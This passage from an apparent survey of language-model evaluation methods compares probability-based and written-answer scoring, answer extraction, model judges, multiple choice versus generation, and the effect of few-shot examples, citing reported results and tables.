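When a benchmark scores a model's written answers instead of its probabilities, accuracy changes much less than individual answers do. Some mismatches turn a right answer into a wrong one, others do the reverse, and many replace one wrong answer with another. The two methods can therefore give similar accuracy even when they disagree on many questions.

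The text answers also depended less on the order of the options. *Look at the Text* measures this by entropy, which is zero if a model always picks the same option and rises as its choices vary. When the options were reordered, Llama2-7B-Chat had an entropy of 1.04 if its answers were read from the first token and 0.68 if they were read from the text. For Mistral-7B, which usually starts its answers with a letter, both were 0.52. So some of the bias towards particular letters that researchers had found in assistants came from reading the wrong token.

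Refusals complicate the choice of method. Llama2-7B-Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its text score there was zero, but its letter probabilities still produced a score. Both scores are valid. The text score describes what a user would get, and the probability score may reflect knowledge that the refusals hide.

### Checking and repairing the first token

An evaluator can test whether the first token's probabilities are informative about the model's answer. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, add up the probabilities of the permitted answers' first tokens and call the total the option mass. In the invented example above, the option mass is 0.001. Ordinary scoring doesn't show this total because it only ranks the options or rescales their probabilities to sum to one.

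In their main experiment, the prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right, and allowed only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as replies. On one item, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost exactly 1, while the five numbers had a combined probability of about five trillionths. When the model wrote freely, it produced "A" and then "50" on a new line. The scoring program had read the probabilities at the position where the model was answering the quoted question, but it still returned a forecast.

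Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at distinguishing questions the reader answered correctly from those it got wrong. Their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen incorrect one, was 0.49. When Guo and colleagues started the model's reply for it with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62.

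A low option mass suggests that comparing the options may be unreliable, but the comparison can still be informative. In another test, "True" and "False" together had a median probability below a billionth, yet comparing their probabilities predicted whether the model's MMLU answers were correct with an AUC of 0.66.

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply for it. Cappelletti and colleagues prefilled "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then read the probabilities of the answer letters as usual. This raised Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score from 33.9% to 72.1%, so its original score had mostly measured how it opens a reply. Qwen-2-7B's score barely changed, from 68.9% to 69.1%. Adding an instruction to the prompt instead was less reliable. It raised Gemma-2-9B to 70.2% but lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B from 65.1% to 58.1%, whereas prefilling raised it to 66.0%.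 Prefilling adds almost no computation, but it makes the model answer immediately, so it can't measure how the model would answer after reasoning.

### Separating scoring from reasoning

*BERT-as-a-Judge* compares probabilities with written answers on a larger scale, using 36 instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters and 15 tasks, without solved examples. Besides the strict mode, in which the model may write only "Final answer:" and its answer, there is a soft mode, in which it may reason first and must close with the same phrase. These are some of the averages, in percent (MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with more options):

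| Benchmark | Log-likelihood | Strict format | Reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39.9 | 59.4 | 62.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 21.1 | 38.0 | 44.3 |
| GPQA | 25.9 | 32.3 | 31.8 |
| GSM8K | not applicable | 43.1 | 73.6 |

*BERT-as-a-Judge* concludes from the first two columns that likelihood scoring severely impairs performance. But the prompts may have differed as well as the scoring. The prompt for written answers listed the options, and the paper doesn't specify whether the prompt for the log-likelihood mode did too. If it didn't, this was cloze scoring, and the models saw the options only when they wrote their answers.

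The results tend to support this. Lee and colleagues read only probabilities, and their models averaged 40.1% on MMLU when the options were hidden and 63.6% when they were shown with letters. They tested different models, but the gap is about as large as the one between 39.9% and 59.4%, and it appeared without any written answers. The 2024 studies make a cleaner comparison because they took both readings from the same prompt. On MMLU, the two readings differed by less than one point for some models and by about 20 points for Gemma-7B.

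Comparing the strict and soft modes isolates the effect of reasoning better, because the model writes its answer in both. Reasoning added 30.5 points on GSM8K and 2.6 on MMLU, as one would expect if MMLU mostly tests recall. GSM8K's word problems take several steps of arithmetic, and a model that must begin with the final number can't write down the intermediate results first. GPQA also calls for reasoning, but its scores didn't improve, probably because many of the models were small and scored near chance, and perhaps because responses were limited to 2,048 tokens. On mathematics benchmarks, then, written answers score higher mostly because reasoning helps.

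### Finding the answer in the text

Evaluations usually extract answers with a regular expression, a search pattern that here looks for "Final answer:" and captures the text after it. If a model instead ends with "So she has 18 eggs left", the pattern finds nothing, and the answer is unparsed. If the model writes "Final answer: B) iron" and the reference answer is "B", the pattern captures "B) iron", and an exact comparison marks a correct answer wrong.

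*BERT-as-a-Judge* measures both losses against grades from Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a large language model that agreed with human graders on 97.5% of 3,212 answers. On open mathematics problems, more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's responses were in the wrong format, and the model lost 30.4 points, 29.0 of them to parsing. Llama-3 8B lost 5.4 points, so pattern matching reduced the larger model's measured lead by 25 points.

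Other models lost points even though they followed the format. On questions about a given passage, Gemma-3 27B lost 28.7 points, all to matching, because its answers were often wordier than the reference. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points, almost all to matching, and fell about 18 places among the 36 models. A score can therefore be unsound even when few answers go unparsed.

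### Patterns, trained graders and model judges

An evaluator can replace the pattern with a small model trained to grade, or use a general language model as a judge. *BERT-as-a-Judge* trained a 210-million-parameter grader on about a million answers that Nemotron had labelled. The grader takes the question, the response and the reference, and outputs the probability that the response is correct. The table shows how often each method's verdict agreed with Nemotron's, in percent. CoQA contains conversational questions about a passage, and MATH contains competition problems.

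| Benchmark | Pattern matching | Trained grader | Model judge (Qwen-3 14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.1 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| GPQA | 68.0 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| CoQA | 67.0 | 88.2 | 80.9 |
| GSM8K | 94.4 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| MATH | 73.3 | 93.7 | 93.6 |

Patterns take almost no compute to run. The trained grader took about 20 hours of GPU time to train and takes roughly a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor. The judge needs no training but is nearly 70 times larger than the grader. Judges also have to be fairly capable, since Qwen-3 0.6B agreed with Nemotron on only 50.2% of MMLU answers.

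The trained grader has an advantage in this table because Nemotron produced both its training labels and the test labels. Some of its lead on CoQA may come from matching how Nemotron labels borderline answers. The differences of a tenth of a point are not meaningful, because Nemotron's labels differ from human judgments on 2.5% of answers.

Running the pattern first and sending only unparsed answers to the grader saves computation, but it doesn't correct answers the pattern parses wrongly. On multiple-choice questions, this combination reached 90.5%, compared with 88.8% for the pattern alone and 97.7% for the grader alone.

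The best evidence on a judge's errors comes from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks in which GPT-5.4 graded 486,620 answers. People checked 80 randomly chosen grading decisions and found no errors. They then checked 120 decisions from the hard cases, where the judge had found no answer or had disagreed with pattern matching, and 113 were correct. GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models tested, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers again. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher when it judged itself.

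### When the two methods rank models differently

The audit includes RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Berriche and colleagues scored open models on it using the models' probabilities and, separately, their written answers, which were extracted by pattern matching. They also tested every model under a standardised procedure that used the model's own chat template, gave it enough room to finish reasoning, and used GPT-5.4 as the judge. The last column gives the mean score across the benchmark's five parts under that procedure.

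| Model | Probabilities | Written, pattern | Written, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 86.6 | 45.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 59.2 | 85.9 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 84.8 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.7 | 25.5 | 84.7 |

Gemma-4 leads Qwen3.6 by 27 points when the models are scored by probabilities, but trails by 40 when a pattern is used to read their written answers. In the last column they are level. Gemma-4's 45.7% therefore came from a failure in how the test produced or read its text, and its probabilities had given about the right result. Qwen3.6's probabilities were misleading, plausibly because the model normally reasons before it answers.

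Agreement between the two methods doesn't prove that a score is right. With both methods, GPT-OSS scored near the 25% expected from guessing, which was about 58 points too low.

Which method gives a model the higher score can depend on the test. Qwen3.6's gap reversed on 100 computer security questions from MMLU, where it scored 80% by probabilities and 57% in writing. Large gaps are uncommon. Llama-3.3's score barely changed between methods on RedSage-Bench, and the median gap in the audit was 2.8 points.

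Some of the audit's largest effects came from ordinary programming choices. RedSage-Bench's released program stops a response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produces a line break before it finishes reasoning, so it originally scored 0.0%. RedSage-Bench also offers several ways to read an answer. The model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole response had to be the correct letter, and 80.0% when the same responses only had to begin with it. On a task about the causes of software flaws, the program excluded unreadable answers when calculating the score. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and it scored 100% because both were correct.

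### Sampling settings

Written answers also depend on how the model picks its tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared four programs that run the GPQA Diamond benchmark. Two of them tell the model to think step by step, and the four programs' default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss with high reasoning effort under different prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

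That range is no larger than chance would produce. With 198 questions and a true accuracy of 77%, the standard error of one run is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 points, and Epoch AI saw differences of the same size when it repeated a single setup. Epoch AI concludes that the prompt typically matters little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks like this one. The choice of company serving the model mattered more. Some providers cut responses short, while testing gpt-oss 120B properly on GPQA Diamond requires a limit above 32,000 tokens.

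Sampling can still matter a great deal for a model that only sometimes follows the answer format. The documentation for CyberMetric, another benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, specifies a temperature of 1.0, but its released program leaves the temperature unset, which meant greedy decoding in the audit. Primus-Merged scored 17.2% with greedy decoding, where it tended to continue the instructions and give no answer, and 57.2% with the documented settings. GPT-5.4's score changed by 0.2 points. Because greedy decoding is repeatable, a model whose most probable reply is malformed will give a malformed reply every time.

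### The case for reading probabilities

The evidence so far favours written answers for assistants. In linguistics, Hu and Levy (2023) argued for using probabilities instead in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. A researcher can test directly whether a model has learned that a verb agrees with its subject by comparing the probabilities of "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". If the researcher instead asks the model which sentence is grammatical, the model must also understand the question, apply its knowledge of the language to a sentence it has been shown, and report the result in the right form. Hu and Levy found that the written judgements were generally worse than the probabilities, so a model that fails when asked may still have the grammatical knowledge.

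*My Answer is C* replies that Hu and Levy themselves limit this advice to tasks that translate easily into a direct measurement of probability, such as comparing two sentences. Questions about law and surveys on public policy don't, because no single string's probability measures whether the model knows the answer. Letter scoring on MMLU resembles the linguists' method, but it measures probability after a question in the prompt, so it has the drawbacks of asking the model a question without letting it finish its reply.

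*Look at the Text* adds that the choice of method should depend on the model. Base models such as the original GPT-3 followed instructions poorly, so their free text was hard to interpret and ranking the options made more sense. That reason no longer applies once a model can write out its choice. Berriche and colleagues are more neutral, arguing that neither method is better in general because each measures a different interaction between the model and the evaluator.

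These replies don't refute the linguists' own argument, because a study of sentence probabilities has no opening phrase to get past and no answer to extract. An assistant model's chat training can still interfere, however, because the sentences are presented without its chat template.

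## Is choosing an answer the same ability as producing one?

A model taking a multiple-choice test is shown the correct answer and only has to pick it out, whether the evaluator takes the letter from the model's probabilities or from its written reply. People who use language models rarely give them a list of answers to choose from. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) estimate that at most 7.2% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations ask for an evaluation or a comparison. They argue that choosing an answer and producing one are separate skills, so multiple choice is a poor test of producing answers. The evidence supports the separation, but which skill models are better at, and by how much, depends on the test.

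### What the options give away

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the positive solution of x² + 3x = 40 and offers the options 4, 5, 8 and 10. A model that can't solve the equation can still choose the correct answer in several ways. A blind guess succeeds one time in four. The model can also eliminate 8 and 10, because 8² is already more than 40, and guess between the other two. It can put each number into the equation and find that 25 + 15 = 40, which takes arithmetic but no algebra. If it makes an error and gets 5.2, it can choose the nearest option. Some lists of options also contain cues unrelated to the question, such as a correct option that is worded more carefully than the rest.

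Only the blind guess is easy to correct for. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses evenly among four options on the others. It scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55. In general, if p is the share of answers known, k the number of options and A the accuracy,

```
A = p + (1 − p) / k
p = (kA − 1) / (k − 1)
```

and an accuracy of 0.55 with four options gives back (2.2 − 1) / 3 = 0.40.

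The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options. On four-option questions, a model that knows 40% of the answers and can eliminate two wrong options on the rest would score 0.70, which the formula converts to 60%. False beliefs have the opposite effect. A model that knows 40%, is firmly wrong on 20% and guesses on the rest would score 0.50, which the formula converts to 33%. If every question on a test has the same number of options, the correction never changes a ranking, because higher accuracy always gives a higher corrected score.

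Exam boards sometimes build the correction into the marks. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies several exam marking schemes to 31 models. Under negative marking on a question with k options, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1/(k − 1), and the model may abstain for 0. A random guess among four options therefore averages 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0, and the average mark of a model that never abstains equals its corrected score. The ranking under negative marking stayed close to the ranking by accuracy. It changed more when models had to pick out the wrong options or could try again after an error. Scores with repeated tries also agreed most closely with LLM Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

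### Answering without the question

To find out how much the options reveal by themselves, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. These are its accuracies on items outside its training set, in percent:

| Benchmark | Chance | Options only |
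|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |

MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo to those in MMLU. The longer list lowered the accuracy expected from random guessing, but not the accuracy achieved from the options alone, without the question. This is perhaps because wrong options written by a language model share a style that a classifier can learn.

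The table shows that the cues exist, but an ordinary model may not use them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) prompted models to reason about the options alone. Every reasoning model did better than every non-reasoning one, and the best, Qwen3 32B, scored 13 points above chance.

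A model may also work out the question from its answer options. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave models only the options from medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions. It may have remembered them from training or inferred them from distinctive options, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

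### Taking the options away

Chandak and colleagues propose a test called answer matching, in which the tested model sees only the question and a judge model compares its written answer with the reference. On the hardest problems in MATH, where a program can check written answers, they measured how closely several evaluation methods agreed with the program's verdicts on Qwen2.5-7B's answers. They used Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

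| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching (Qwen3 1.7B) | 0.97 |
| Model judge without the reference answer (DeepSeek v3) | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

The figure for multiple choice is low because the same model often picks the right option for a problem it can't solve without seeing the options. These cases made up 85% of the disagreements. Bad grading isn't the cause, since a program can check a letter without error.

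Chandak and colleagues had people grade models' written answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions. When recent models, even small ones, checked the answers against a reference, they agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. The people used the same reference answers, so this agreement doesn't show that the references are correct. On GPQA Diamond, scores fell by more than 20% without the options, and the best model reached 60%. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up the ranking, while Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro.

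Without their options, many multiple-choice questions make no sense or have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues removed such questions, which cut their data by more than half and left mostly science and mathematics. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept all 2,576 of their medical questions, and the mean accuracy of 12 models fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without. An expert agreed with 49 of 50 of the judge's verdicts, so grading errors are an unlikely cause, but vague questions probably explain part of the drop. The drop was smaller in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), where six chatbots answered 150 news questions. They scored 86.9% with five options and 70.2% or 71.1% without, depending on the grader, and the differences between chatbots changed little.

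Findings differ on which models gain most from seeing the options. Raman and colleagues found that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and that reasoning models gained even more. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared a larger and a smaller model from each of six companies and found that the smaller models gained more. The larger models led by 10.1 points with options and by 13.4 without, and the lead was wider without options in all six pairs. Grading may explain some of the difference. Raman and colleagues compared written answers with the reference using a program that could reject a correct answer worded differently, whereas Nananukul and Kejriwal used a model as judge.

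### When the options start to help

Raman and colleagues also varied when the options appeared. When a model had to finish reasoning before seeing the options and then pick a letter at once, multiple choice remained a good proxy for its written answers. The advantage of multiple choice came from reasoning with the options in view. Picking the nearest option was a minor part of that advantage, occurring in about 23% of the cases that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them.

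Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, ran a similar experiment with agents that search through a video before they answer a question about it. They saved each agent's search, which it had made without options, and then revealed the options only for the final choice. On the benchmark NExT-QA, one agent's results were:

| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
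| Written answer, graded by Claude | 55.5 |
| Written answer, matched to the nearest option by another model | 78.4 |
| Options revealed at the last step | 85.5 |
| Options visible from the start | 85.5 |

The options didn't improve the search. Much of their benefit came from specifying what kind of answer was expected, since matching answers to the options added 23 points without another look at the video. Letting the agent choose for itself added seven more. The agent could still have chosen by elimination, so the 85.5% score doesn't measure what it understood unaided. On the long videos of LVBench, a different agent scored 3.4 points lower when it saw the options only at the end.

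### One store of knowledge or several?

All this is consistent with the idea that a model stores each fact once and can recognise it more easily than state it. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested that idea by tracking 230 facts, such as the capital of France, through the training of two OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They asked for each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false judgements.

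A fact counted as retrievable in a format once the model's average probability for the correct answer, adjusted for chance, passed 0.6. The model counted as competent in a format once it could retrieve a quarter of the facts that way. With a single store, a fact should become available in a format as soon as the model is competent in it and can retrieve the fact in some other format:

```
step(fact, format) ≤ max( step(fact, any other format), step(format) )
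```

If a model can complete "The capital of France is" at checkpoint 20 and becomes competent at multiple choice at checkpoint 35, it should be able to choose Paris by checkpoint 35. In 47.9% of the testable cases for the smaller model and 50.3% for the larger one, the model could not choose the correct answer by the predicted checkpoint.

Facts carried over better from producing to choosing than the other way round. When a fact had appeared in a format that requires the model to produce the answer, it appeared on time in another format in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the pair of formats. For facts that had appeared in a format with choices, the range was 3% to 42%. Both ranges exclude true-or-false questions as the second format, which the models learned late and where the rates were higher. When a model could fill in a blank with a fact, it could reliably go on to use that fact in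 open questions, but facts it could pick from a list appeared late or never in sentence completion.

A model could learn to answer in one format later than in another and still use a single store of facts, because a weakly learned fact could be strong enough for an easy format but too weak for a hard one. Elhelo and colleagues tested this by modeling each log-probability as the sum of a fact's strength and a format's difficulty. This model fit the data poorly, and the particular combination of fact and format explained 23% of the variation in the finished 7B model. However, a poor fit can also occur because probabilities have a ceiling.

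Switching off parts of the network gives more direct evidence. For each fact and format, Elhelo and colleagues searched for a small set of components that the model needs only for that combination. In a test on countries' official languages, removing these components cut accuracy in the target format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy fell by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format. Because the search rewarded separation, the results show that separable parts exist, but not that they hold the whole fact. When a model reasoned before answering, removing the target format's components hurt accuracy less, and removing another format's components hurt it more. This suggests that reasoning can give a model a second way to retrieve a fact. A wrong answer in one format is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact.

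### Models that write better than they judge

Sometimes choosing is the harder task. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, both at writing a response and at choosing one from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one of the models beat people at writing but trailed them at choosing. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

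The two tasks weren't equally strict, because human raters accepted any suitable written response, while only one option on the list was correct. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, add that the deliberately difficult wrong options may account for the result. How hard it is to choose an answer depends largely on how the options are written.

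A cleaner test has a model judge its own answers. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) reports that models sometimes give an answer and then contradict it when asked whether it is right. Fine-tuning for consistency reduced the problem on six tasks and improved the answers, the judgements or both, without labelled data. The problem persists in newer models. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), the agreement between ten models' answers and their later judgements varied with the model and the type of test, even after a correction for chance. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, reports that the better answerer is not always the better judge, and that OpenAI's o3 was a stronger judge than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

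A model can be consistent even if its probability of producing an answer differs from the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. When asked for a prime number below ten, for example, it can give 2, 3, 5 and 7 a probability of 0.25 each and still be almost certain that each one is correct. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) therefore defines a model as consistent if the answers it will produce are exactly the ones it judges valid.

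### What a harder format hides

To choose the right answer, a model only has to rank it above the listed wrong ones, even if it would have written something else. Psychologists see a similar gap in infants, who at six to nine months look at an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. Hu and Frank use the term "task demand" for difficulty in a test that is unrelated to the ability it targets, and they argue that task demands hide the most ability in the weakest models.

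Researchers gave 13 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, number-pattern puzzles and trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. The gap in scores between choosing an answer and writing one tended to be smaller in larger models. This trend was statistically significant for the puzzles but not for the trick questions, and it didn't appear in the Pythia family. During the training of OLMo 7B, scores on the puzzles also rose earlier when the model chose an answer than when it wrote one.

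Part of this pattern may come from guessing. Hu and Frank measured the gap in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. A model with no ability might get 25% by choosing among four options and 1% by writing, a gap of 3.5. A capable model that gets 80% and 70% has a gap of 0.5. Hu and Frank's word-prediction test avoids this problem because it has no options. On that test, models gave the right word a lower log-probability when asked for the next word than when given the text to continue, in line with Hu and Levy's results. The loss was again largest in small models.

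Exploitation and task demands could each explain the same gap. When small models' scores drop more than larger models' without options, as in the medical study, the options may have inflated their scores, or having to write an answer may have hidden what they knew. An experiment in which the model always chooses can help to decide between these explanations. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, pooled the 20 options from five questions about the same passage and asked models to assign one to each question. An option that is easy to dismiss for one question may be the right answer to another, so elimination helps less.

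On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3% and Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 46.7%. The longer prompt didn't cause the drop, because when Eltahir and colleagues filled the pool with answers to unrelated questions instead, every text model scored at least as well as in the ordinary test. Weak models therefore owe part of their multiple-choice scores to eliminating wrong options. Task demands may also contribute, since pooling doesn't test what happens when a model has to write an answer.

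### The case for keeping multiple choice

Graders can disagree about written answers, but not about which letter is correct on a multiple-choice test with an answer key. Piercy and colleagues had two models judge the same answers to NExT-QA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 63.2% of them and GPT-5.4 mini accepted 54.0%. Repeating the grading with the same judge hardly changed the score, so the uncertainty comes from the choice of judge. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for instance by giving several answers at once. They suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that readers will suspect a model that excels only under the matcher.

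Cost is no longer much of a reason to prefer multiple choice. Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching was no more expensive for 17 models, because the models wrote longer replies when given options. They tended to solve the problem first, then go through the options if their answer wasn't listed.

Guessing also adds noise. If a model knows 40% of the answers on a 198-question test, its score has a standard error of 3.5 points when it writes the answers and never gets one right by luck. When it chooses among four options and the evaluator corrects the score for guessing, the standard error is 4.7 points, and the test would need about 1.8 times as many questions to be equally precise.

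Multiple choice is more reliable when only the order of the models matters. Rankings before and after pooling correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 on the four main text benchmarks, but only 0.65 to 0.82 on images and video. With cloze scoring, multiple choice is also useful early in training. Some jobs do consist of choosing, and Balepur and colleagues mention grading other models' answers and reordering search results.

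Evaluators can reduce the role of luck while keeping the multiple-choice format. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one misspelt sentence among a hundred, which lowers the chance of guessing correctly to 1%. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) repeats each question and checks whether the model is consistently right. With five options, a model that guesses every time has about a one in ten million chance of being right ten times out of ten. But repetition does not protect against cues, because a model that picks an option for its wording will pick it every time.

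## What do worked examples in the prompt change?

OLMES puts five solved examples before every test question, and Hugging Face's ranking put 25 before each ARC-Challenge question. Such examples can add tens of points to a score. This invented prompt, for judging film reviews, has two:

```
Review: The plot drags.         Sentiment: Negative
Review: I laughed throughout.   Sentiment: Positive
Review: The songs are lovely.   Sentiment:
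```

A model could learn four things from these examples. The answer format is one word after "Sentiment:". The labels are Positive and Negative, rather than "good" and "bad" or a number of stars. The inputs are short film reviews. The rule is that praise gets Positive and complaints get Negative. A model has probably learned that rule in pretraining, so the examples could raise its score even if it takes only the format and the labels from them. An experimenter can separate the effects of the four by corrupting one at a time and measuring how far the score falls.

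### GPT-3 with and without examples

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with no examples, with one, and with several, usually a few dozen. These are some of the scores, in percent (TriviaQA and WebQuestions ask for facts, without a text to look them up in):

| Benchmark | None | One | Several |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| WinoGrande | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
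| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

Examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score by 7 points on TriviaQA and 27 on WebQuestions. A solved question about one fact rarely contains the answer to another, so most of the gain on WebQuestions must come from showing what sort of answer the benchmark accepts. Brown and colleagues suggest that its questions, or the style of its answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text. Translation is a clearer case, because one sentence pair can't teach a model Romanian. From Romanian to English, GPT-3's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, was 19.9 with no examples, 38.6 with one and 39.5 with 64.

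On LAMBADA, where the examples introduced a fill-in-the-blank format, a single example gave lower accuracy than none. Several examples raised the largest model's accuracy by 10 points and lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. Brown and colleagues called the use of examples "in-context learning", but left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it learned in training.

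### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether models use the rule by breaking it. They put 16 examples in the prompt and gave each one a label at random. Across six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and up to 26 datasets, scores fell by only 0 to 5 points compared with correct labels. The average loss was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Min and colleagues then spoiled the other things that examples supply:

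| Change to the examples | What it takes away | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels from the right set | The rule | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Random English words as labels | The rule and the label set | 5 to 16 points lower still |
| Unrelated sentences as inputs, with random labels | The rule and the kind of input | 3 to 16 points lower still |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | The format | No better than having no examples, or worse |

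Random words lower performance when a model predicts the label from the text, but they lowered it by at most 2 points when Min and colleagues had a model score the text after each possible label instead. Unrelated sentences also made little difference to one version of MetaICL, a GPT-2 model with extra training on prompts that contain examples.

Random labels are also a fairly gentle test, because when there are two possible labels, about half are right by chance. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification, though it still did better than with no examples. Some datasets also had large effects that the averages don't show. Even with random labels, GPT-J lost almost 14 points on one dataset of financial sentences.

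*Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, a 2022 reply, fits a straight line to accuracy as the share of correct labels changes. Over 17 datasets, each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points on average, or roughly 31 points from all correct to all wrong. On a hate speech dataset, the difference for GPT-J was as large as 80 points. Where labels hardly mattered, the model was often doing little better than chance. A model that can't do a task has little accuracy to lose, so including such tasks makes correct labels look less important than they are.

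The reply also measures the share of the examples' benefit that depends on correct labels:

```
(score with correct labels − score with random labels)
/ (score with correct labels − score with no examples)
```

In an invented example, a model scores 80% when the examples in the prompt have correct labels and 75% when they have random ones. If it scores 50% with no examples, the correctly labeled examples add 30 points, and randomizing the labels loses 5 of them, or 17%. If it scores 73% with no examples, they add only 7 points, and the same loss is 71% of the gain. A five-point loss can therefore be a small part of what the examples contribute or most of it.

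### Larger models follow the rule

Model size explains part of the disagreement. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared correct and random labels with a third condition, which replaced the labels with numbers and gave no instructions. To score well in that condition, a model has to work out from the examples which number goes with which class. They drew a new assignment for every prompt, because even "0" tends to be associated with Negative in a model's training text.

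The experiments covered 16 classification datasets and the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT model families. When the examples in the prompt had random labels, scores stayed roughly flat as models grew and as examples were added. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance with eight of these examples. When arbitrary numbers replaced the real labels, small models scored poorly, and scores rose steeply with model size. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT-66B did as well with numbers as with the real labels. A small model thus uses examples mainly to recognise a task, while a large one can also learn a new rule from them.

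In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in the examples, so that good reviews were "negative" and bad ones "positive". They graded the test answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the examples would do worse than chance. Small models barely changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, not far from the 9.7% it would have scored by reversing every answer. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also reports that swapped labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse.

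Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made PaLM models better at learning an arbitrary rule from examples but worse at overriding the ordinary meaning of "positive" and "negative". With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the tuned Flan-PaLM-8B beat the base model PaLM-8B by 9.6 points. With swapped labels, no Flan-PaLM model fell clearly below chance, whereas base PaLM went as low as 31%. The second effect may not be true of instruction tuning in general, since text-davinci-002 is also instruction-tuned.

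### What else the examples teach

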